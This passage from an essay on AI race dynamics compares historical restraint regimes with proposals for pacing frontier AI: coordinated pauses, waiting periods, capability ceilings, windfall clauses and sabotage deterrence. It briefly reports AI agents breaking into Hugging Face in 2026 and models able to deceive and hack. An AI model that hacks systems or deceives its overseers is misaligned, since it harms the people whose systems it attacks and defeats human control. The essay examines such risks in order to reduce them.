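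Poorer countries had done little to cause the problem and had less to gain from solving it, so they received more time and, from 1991, money. By 2025 richer countries had pledged $5.1 billion, of which $3.9 billion had been paid out, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The fund has approved projects in 144 countries.

Some people still cheated. A US tax helped triple the price of many of these chemicals by the mid-1990s, and smuggling became so profitable that the industry estimated up to 20% of CFCs in use came from the black market. A more serious breach came after 2012, when levels of one banned chemical, CFC-11, started falling more slowly than they should have. Scientists reported this only in May 2018, and a year later others traced much of the pollution to eastern China, as Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been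 traced to China* recounts. By 2019 emissions had fallen back to their earlier level.

The Montreal Protocol survived even though illegal CFCs from China went undetected for more than five years, because they gave China no lasting advantage over other members. Detection that slow would be useless in an agreement between AI developers whose capabilities are a few months apart.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

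In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling airliner with engines that burned much less fuel. Boeing had been considering a completely new aircraft. In July 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, announced a large order from Airbus. Within six weeks Boeing had approved the 737 MAX, a quicker alternative that put new engines on a design from the 1960s.

The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which could push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. In Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, faulty sensor readings made MCAS force an airliner's nose down until it crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people.

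The most detailed account of the commercial pressure is a September 2020 report by the Democratic majority of the US House transportation committee. It found that competition with the A320neo had led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule. Airlines wanted a plane that their existing 737 pilots could fly without simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required such training. Boeing therefore had a strong reason to make the MCAS software seem minor. It did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that in 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic.

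The same pressure reached the FAA because the agency had long let Boeing employees certify parts of the aircraft on its behalf. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion and admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS, although a jury acquitted one of the pilots the following year.

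Competition was one of several causes. Indonesian investigators listed nine factors in the first crash, including a wrongly calibrated replacement sensor and poor coordination in the cockpit. Airbus faced the same competition but avoided Boeing's mistake, partly because its aircraft sat higher off the ground and took larger engines more easily. Still, the case is good evidence that competition can weaken a binding rule without any government repealing it. Fear of large losses also did not make Boeing careful enough. Regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months in the United States and for longer in many other countries, which cost the company far more than a second sensor or some simulator training would have.

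The employees who certified the 737 MAX depended on the company they were checking, as AI evaluators do. Aviation regulators had more power than any AI evaluator has now, because airlines may not fly an aircraft without the regulators' approval.

### How often societies turn technologies down

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that restraint is far more common than people think. She lists technologies she believes would be valuable but have been held back by concerns about safety or ethics, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and some medical research. US regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease kills about 500,000 people a year. She adds that even weak obstacles can delay something useful. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made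 a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) makes a similar argument about technologies with strategic value. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of technologies being delayed or abandoned, though he says many still need analysis.

These lists show that restraint happens, but not how often. To measure that, someone would have to start with technologies that looked both dangerous and profitable at the time, and count how many their developers held back. A list of abandoned technologies will include some that were never much use. Grace acknowledges this, saying of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons that "maybe these just aren't useful". The lists may also leave out real cases of restraint, because people forget technologies that nobody built.

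Several of Grace's examples look weaker considering what the developer stood to gain. A strep A vaccine would have been worth a great deal to the public but much less to a company, because most strep A deaths are in poor countries. Nixon gave up biological weapons when his advisers saw little use for them, while Soviet leaders saw more use for theirs and kept them. DuPont gave up CFCs when it expected to earn more from the substitutes. Nuclear weapons hardly belong on the list, because the world once had some 70,000 warheads. Fracking and genetically modified crops met strong resistance in Europe but spread quickly in the United States, where companies expected large profits.

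Biologists held back recombinant DNA research even though it was enormously valuable, but only for a few years. Grace's best example may be the genetic modification of people, which almost no country pursues even though no treaty bans it worldwide. When a Chinese scientist edited the genes of babies, China imprisoned him. But any advantage to a country would take decades to appear, as the children grew up, so a government that waits loses little to its rivals. An AI developer, by contrast, expects to earn money from a new model within weeks.

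Grace replies that an AI system that would probably destroy its makers is worthless to them, however valuable it seems, so they have no reason to build it. That is correct, but it restrains only developers who believe the system is that dangerous.

### Five conditions compared with AI

Five conditions help explain why some of these limits lasted longer than others. The ratings below are rough judgements and apply only to what each agreement limited, so the naval entry covers battleships but not cruisers. "Penalties" means disadvantages that members or regulators deliberately impose on those who stay out.

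| Case | Few actors | Visible breaches | Available substitutes | Small gain from cheating | Penalties for staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SALT and ABM Treaty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | No | Yes, for nuclear powers | Disputed | No |
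| Recombinant DNA guidelines | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Only for federally funded work |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes, among producers | Partly | Few at first, then many | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft certification (737 MAX) | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI in late 2026 | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |

The substitutes in the arms treaties were often other weapons or kinds of testing, such as cruisers, extra warheads and underground tests. They made agreement easier but also let the competition continue. The Montreal Protocol is the only case in which the substitute removed most of the danger, though some of the new chemicals turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Penalties for staying out greatly helped an agreement that needed almost every country to join, but they were not essential to the arms treaties among a few powers.

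AI only partly meets the first condition. About ten developers in two countries build the most capable models, fewer than the laboratories that observed the 1974 moratorium. Experts disagree about how long this will last. Open-weight models and better algorithms let more groups reach a given capability each year, but the newest models still need far more chips than most groups can afford.

Breaches of shared AI rules would be partly visible, because outsiders can find large data centres but cannot easily tell what the chips are computing. This makes AI easier to monitor than biological weapons but harder than battleships. People who expect most future progress to come from better algorithms would rate breaches as less visible.

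Whether advanced AI has adequate substitutes is also disputed. Supporters of a limit argue that narrower systems and existing models could provide most of what people want from AI, much as weakened bacteria let biologists continue their research. But Anthropic and OpenAI are investing in systems that can do their own research, and no narrower product would give them the same advantage. A good medical model would also not satisfy a government that wanted military superiority.

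AI gets a "no" on the gain from cheating because a few months of secret progress could be worth a great deal to a company and perhaps more to a state. This is the most disputed score. Those who doubt that any lead in AI would be decisive expect rivals to catch up, as they did after most earlier inventions. Those who think a race would probably end in catastrophe, which is a premise of Grace's argument, see no gain from cheating. If either group is right, AI is closer to the successful treaties than the table suggests.

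No country or company now faces a penalty for refusing shared limits on AI, because no binding limits exist. American controls on chip exports could in principle serve the same purpose as the trade limits on CFCs. But they currently apply to China regardless of what it does about safety, whereas the Montreal Protocol let members lift the trade ban for any country that met the protocol's limits.

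## Proposals to change the incentives

The argument for racing rests on four premises: being ahead is an advantage, caution slows progress, nobody can be sure rivals will slow down, and no authority binds them all. Most proposals for restraint try to make at least one of these premises false or less important.

### Pausing when a test fails

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its own model and stops work loses ground to rivals who carry on, which gives it a reason not to look very hard. Alaga and Schuett try to lower this cost of caution by having everyone stop together. Their coordinated pausing has five steps:

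1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and on similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Besides pausing training, developers would postpone releases, stop publishing related research, and restrict access to similar models already in use. Nobody can restrict access to a model once its parameters are public, so Alaga and Schuett want participants not to publish the parameters of frontier models. Their four versions of the scheme range from voluntary pauses under public pressure to pauses required by law.

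Alaga and Schuett leave open what counts as failing and which models are "similar". The agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would surely have counted as a failure, but it is unclear whether Anthropic, which had not trained those agents, would then have had to stop work on Claude because it could also hack. A narrow definition of "similar" would let most rivals carry on, while a broad one would let one company's accident halt the industry. Alaga and Schuett propose setting the bar for failure very high, so that pauses are rare. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", though much of the disagreement is probably about which capabilities are dangerous enough.

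### The employees' letter and Amodei's first plan

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of US frontier developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The letter mainly addresses the premise that nobody can be sure what rivals will do. It was easy to support because it asked for the means to slow down rather than a slowdown, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it publicly.

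In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, identify three claims behind the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that an option to slow down is a good response. They are uncertain about the danger but favour steps that would do little harm if it proved exaggerated. This is sensible for verification technology, which could take years to develop, because a government that waited until it was sure of the danger would have no way to check compliance with an agreement.

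Two months later, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps, which could overlap, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would admit embedded evaluators. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. According to Miller, Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss joint limits on pace. In a passage reprinted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he also wrote that regulating every US frontier developer would work best because it would cover unwilling developers too.

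Amodei's case for slowing down now is that researchers could use the time to learn how to control dangerous models. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that period were too weak for researchers to learn much about this from them. Current models can deceive and hack, so researchers can study those problems directly. He believes an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk.

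Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors work only because the government backs them with serious penalties. Evaluators without that backing could still assure companies in a stag hunt that their rivals are cooperating, but they would not restrain a company that preferred to race whatever its rivals did.

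### A speed limit in law

Amodei had already called for binding rules in June. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, took the Federal Aviation Administration as his model and proposed outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed. His November essay goes further by covering what a company does with a model before release. Its five principles, as summarised by Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), are:

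- **Risk assessment:** a developer assesses the risks before it trains a new frontier model or uses it internally.
- **Testing and auditing:** government agencies or licensed organisations test the model, and the government can block its training, internal use or release.
- **Embedded evaluators:** independent assessors have access like that of employees.
- **A speed limit:** a new model has to wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before it helps build more advanced ones.
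- **Pacing:** developers meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

Such a law would supply the missing authority, but only inside the United States. The waiting period is its most unusual part. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an agency could extend it, and Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

Suppose a company must wait before using each new model. A new model takes eight months of research at the starting speed, and each one doubles the speed of research once the company is allowed to use it. During the wait, researchers keep using the best model already permitted.

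| Model | Completed with no wait | Completed with a three-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 8 | Month 8 |
| 2 | Month 12 | Month 13.5 |
| 3 | Month 14 | Month 17 |
| 4 | Month 15 | Month 19 |
| 5 | Month 15.5 | Month 20.5 |

Without a wait, the gaps between models keep halving. The wait delays the fifth model by five months, but the gaps still shrink. Model 4 arrives two months after Model 3, while people are still studying Model 3. Real training runs would slow this process, because chips need time to run however good the researchers are. But if AI research accelerated this sharply, the agency's power to extend the wait would matter more than whether the law initially set it at 60 or 90 days.

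Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could shut it down. An official with that power could favour a friendly company or punish a critical one. Amodei does address this briefly. In June he asked for safeguards against political favouritism, and in November he proposed that the power to block a model be subject to a defined administrative process. But a process that allows appeals takes time, and the company could keep using the model in the meantime unless the law made it stop.

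Companies could also comply with such a law only on paper. thezvi doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company could not game. He notes that Anthropic wrote a safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and takes this as proof that a company will write one document for the law and another "for real". Independent audits would help only if the auditor could reject a report.

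### OpenAI's moving ceiling

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Amodei's November essay in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. For the first, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model.

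A ceiling would reduce the reward for being ahead, because the first company to reach it would have to wait while others caught up. However, raising the ceiling would start a new race among closely matched developers, the situation Armstrong and colleagues found most dangerous.

The proposal needs a measure of capability, and OpenAI favours perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that gives each correct next piece of text a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. But the score depends on how the developer divides text into pieces. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of 1/16. One treats the word as a single piece and has a perplexity of 16. The other treats it as two pieces, gives each a probability of 1/4, and has a perplexity of 4.

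Developers could correct for this by measuring prediction per character on the same text, but other problems would remain. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Perplexity is also a poor way to compare models with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022) that even small, old language models beat people at predicting the next token, despite being far worse than people at most other tasks.

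OpenAI published its own perplexity results over time as a step towards a shared measure. The results come from the company's internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. OpenAI also does not say who would enforce the ceiling. Altman calls it "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. Until those details are settled, rivals cannot tell what they would be agreeing to.

### Sharing the prize

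If a race is dangerous because the winner takes everything, developers could promise in advance to share the winnings. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies sign contracts to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. In one illustrative schedule, a company would owe nothing on profits below 0.1% of the world's annual output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% above that. With world output at about $115 trillion, a company with profits of $100 billion would owe nothing, and one with profits of $2.3 trillion would owe about $240 billion.

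*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds such a promise to Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race. In the extended model, companies benefit from signing in a wide range of cases, sign more often when the race is more dangerous, and seldom want to withdraw after learning one another's capabilities.

A calculation in the original race model shows why signing can be worthwhile. If the leader's capability is 0.2 above the runner-up's, and a safe win is worth W to the winner and L to the loser, the leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.2 × W/(W − L) without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster when the winner keeps everything and when it gives away a fifth.

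| | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner keeps everything | 60% | 80% |
| Gives away a fifth, worth nothing to the loser | 47% | 80% |
| Gives away a fifth, worth half as much to the loser | 20% | 77% |

A windfall clause benefits even the winner when the rivals are moderately hostile and the loser values the winner's gift. The winner gives up a fifth of the prize, but its chance of a safe win doubles from 40% to 80%. Between bitter rivals, the clause barely improves safety, and the leader would do worse by signing. Windfall clauses are therefore more promising for companies than for hostile states.

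The main doubt is whether a company would pay. A developer rich enough to owe hundreds of billions of dollars could move its profits, fight the contract in court or lobby to change the law. In 2019 OpenAI capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and promised the rest to its nonprofit parent. It removed the caps in 2025, long before any investor could have reached them. Supporters can reply that a contract with outside beneficiaries would be harder to undo than a company's own structure. A tax would be even harder to avoid, and Amodei suggested in June that governments might tax AI companies to support people who lose work permanently. But he meant the tax to spread the benefits of AI, and a tax that took only a small share of the winner's profits would do little to reduce the pressure to race.

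### Keeping a lead in order to spend it

Amodei asks the United States to slow down and also to keep tight controls on chip exports to China. On his account, the two requests are compatible because the controls help preserve a long lead, and a country with a long lead can delay its models without falling behind, even if its rival never agrees to anything.

By slowing down alone, a country can gain no more time than its lead. If American developers worked at half speed while Chinese developers kept going at full speed, a seven-month lead would last 14 months, and American safety researchers would gain seven months compared with full speed. A lead of four to eight months therefore cannot provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic set as a goal in May would be just enough. This explains why Amodei supports three export control bills, which thezvi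 identifies as the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security Acts. The alternative is for Chinese developers to slow down too, either by agreement or because they have less American work to follow.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Amodei does not explain how a small advantage in models would become military domination, or why factories, energy and alliances would matter so little. Bauschard also asks why the United States should expect to control an AI powerful enough to make these irrelevant. A supporter of the strategy can fear both Chinese misuse and loss of control, and using a lead to work on safety would help with both. The objection holds, however, if the United States does not use its lead this way.

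Nothing in the strategy forces the leader to use its lead to slow down. The drawbacks of each month of delay are easy to see, and the leader can always say it needs a slightly larger lead first. Passing export controls and a waiting period in the same law would make the promise to slow down more credible, because Congress would be slowing American developers at the same time as Chinese ones. A later Congress could still repeal the waiting period and keep the controls.

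### Threatening to sabotage a rival

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) relies on deterrence instead of agreement. In it, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue that no great power would let a rival gain control of the world through AI. A threatened power would first sabotage the rival's project, using spies, cyberattacks on the training run or, as a last resort, strikes on data centres. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it already exists. A state that expected its project to be sabotaged would gain less by trying to get ahead.

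The threat works only if each side can tell when the other is close. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states could easily miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. A breakthrough in algorithms is not visible in the way a large data centre is. Hendrycks and his co-authors can answer that AI companies are poorly protected against spies, so a rival government may know a good deal about their work. That answer weakens as companies improve their security, which almost everyone else in the debate wants them to do.

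A state also has to risk war to carry out the threat. Suppose it considers war and a rival's victory equally bad, and that sabotage has a 50% chance of stopping the rival and a 10% chance of starting a war. Sabotage is then worth the risk only if the state thinks the rival has more than a 20% chance of success. Early in a project, the state may be too unsure of the rival's chances to act. Later it may have only days to respond, and a rival that expected an attack would have reason to hide its work or hurry.

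*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests reducing the danger by agreeing in advance on which actions would provoke which responses, and by building data centres away from cities. Nuclear deterrence is a limited precedent, because it threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone would notice. Sabotage would come before any attack and would rely on intelligence estimates, which can be badly wrong. In 1960, the US Air Force's estimate of Soviet missiles was 50 times too high. The threat of sabotage may still discourage an open bid for superintelligence, but using it to back up inspections would be much safer than using it to replace them.

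### The charge that pacing would create a cartel

Many critics think the proposals would mainly benefit the companies making them. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes a strategy of raising rivals' costs, in which Anthropic accepts evaluators voluntarily and then asks governments to require them of everyone else. Il Foglio compares this to the economist Bruce Yandle's "Bootleggers and Baptists", named after the illegal sellers who profited from bans on selling alcohol and the preachers who campaigned for them. It sees Amodei as both the campaigner and the one who profits.

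The cost of evaluators could be a serious obstacle for a newcomer. Anthropic has hired Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's annual sales at their third-quarter pace. A company with $1 billion in annual sales would have to spend 20% of its sales to match that. Training a model with 10^26 operations would cost the company about $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, which is less than one year of evaluation.

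The evaluators' independence is also in question. The American Conservative says that METR receives some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Hot Air goes much further, claiming that Anthropic and its associates directly control the institutions that would regulate AI. Shared funders and family ties do not amount to control, but they are a good reason for a public body to choose and pay the evaluators.

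A company that sincerely wanted to slow down, but feared its rivals, would also ask for a rule that bound everyone, so the request alone is little evidence of Anthropic's motives. The details are better evidence. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he says complying with a federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Companies seeking protection usually want the opposite. The waiting period he proposes applies to models that advance the frontier, so it would slow the leaders most and help others catch up. But the export controls he supports would weaken the competitors with the lowest prices.

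The cartel charge is most convincing against a private agreement on pace. If the leading companies all slowed equally, they would keep their places and save money on the next model, while customers waited longer for better products. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks. According to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, Altman said in September that companies need not wait for an exemption or a law before starting to reassure the public. The charge is weaker against a public law whose duties grow with a company's size, because Congress would set the pace and smaller companies could lobby against it.

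### The charge that pacing is too weak

Other critics think Amodei asks for far too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban AI too powerful for people to control. In their view, developing such a system more slowly only postpones disaster. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely.

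thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. The answer would separate his fear of China from his confidence in the technology. If he would still say no, even a perfect treaty would not satisfy him, and the disagreement would be about how dangerous AI is. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would find out in time.

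A ban would need most of the same oversight as a limit on the pace of AI development. In both cases, inspectors would have to find large training runs, and officials would have to decide which systems were too powerful. Pacing could therefore be a step towards a ban, but it could also become a substitute for one if Congress passed a mild law and considered the matter settled.

Both criticisms can be true of the same law. A law that required long reports but gave nobody the power to stop a training run would burden small companies without restricting the most dangerous work. Adding that power and limiting the duties to the largest developers would address much of both criticisms.

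### Whether faster competition is safer

Some people think slowing down would itself be dangerous. Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that safety researchers learn by working with advanced models, and that computing power would pile up during a pause. When the pause ended, developers could use all of that power at once, and capabilities would jump. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI similarly preferred to start the transition to AGI early and move through it gradually.

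The danger of a jump depends on how long developers wait. If the computing power available for the largest training run grows fourfold a year, it grows 16-fold during a two-year halt but only about 1.4-fold in 90 days. The objection is therefore strong against a long halt that ends suddenly but weak against a short wait between models. A limit that rose in steps would also avoid most of the jump. The need to learn from advanced models was a good argument in 2023, as Amodei accepts, but researchers now have many such models that they do not yet understand.

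Competition makes it less likely that one company or government will control the most capable AI, which could let it impose its will on everyone else. Altman and Brockman still give this as a reason to keep competing. It is a good argument against letting only one favoured developer go ahead, but a rule that binds all developers need not reduce their number. More competitors may also mean more chances for one to make a catastrophic mistake.

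Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise that superintelligent AI calls for drastic measures. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with people and organisations remaining in control. They argue that if this view is right, drastic interventions would make things much worse, and they recommend making society more resilient to accidents and attacks. The break-ins of 2026 have made it harder to assume that companies will control their systems, but they do not refute the argument, because careless testing can explain much of what happened and better management could prevent similar incidents. Resilience is worth having whichever view is right, but society will have little time to build it if AI soon speeds up its own development as sharply as Amodei fears.

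### What governments and companies had adopted by early December 2026

Voluntary commitments had gone furthest where they cost companies least speed.

| Proposal | Adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing | Separate pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic | Any duty to pause when a rival's model fails |
| Employees' letter | Early US-China talks on testing methods | A joint programme to build tools for pacing |
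| Embedded evaluators | Commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI; similar steps in the White House Accord | A legal requirement, or full employee-like access |
| Antitrust waiver | Nothing | Permission to agree on limits |
| Amodei's five principles | Parts of them, voluntarily, by Anthropic, including a 14-day wait | A federal law |
| OpenAI's ceiling | Publication of OpenAI's perplexity results | A number, a timetable or an enforcer |
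| Windfall clause | Nothing by a leading developer | A binding contract |
| Keeping a lead | US export controls | A commitment to spend the lead on safety |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Nothing in public | Agreed red lines |
| Ban on superintelligence | A bill by Casar and Sanders | A law |

On 4 December King Charles presented ten principles for AI, developed with Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others. One is that prudence at the frontier is common sense. According to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), the principles do not prescribe a system of regulation, so a company can endorse them without slowing down.
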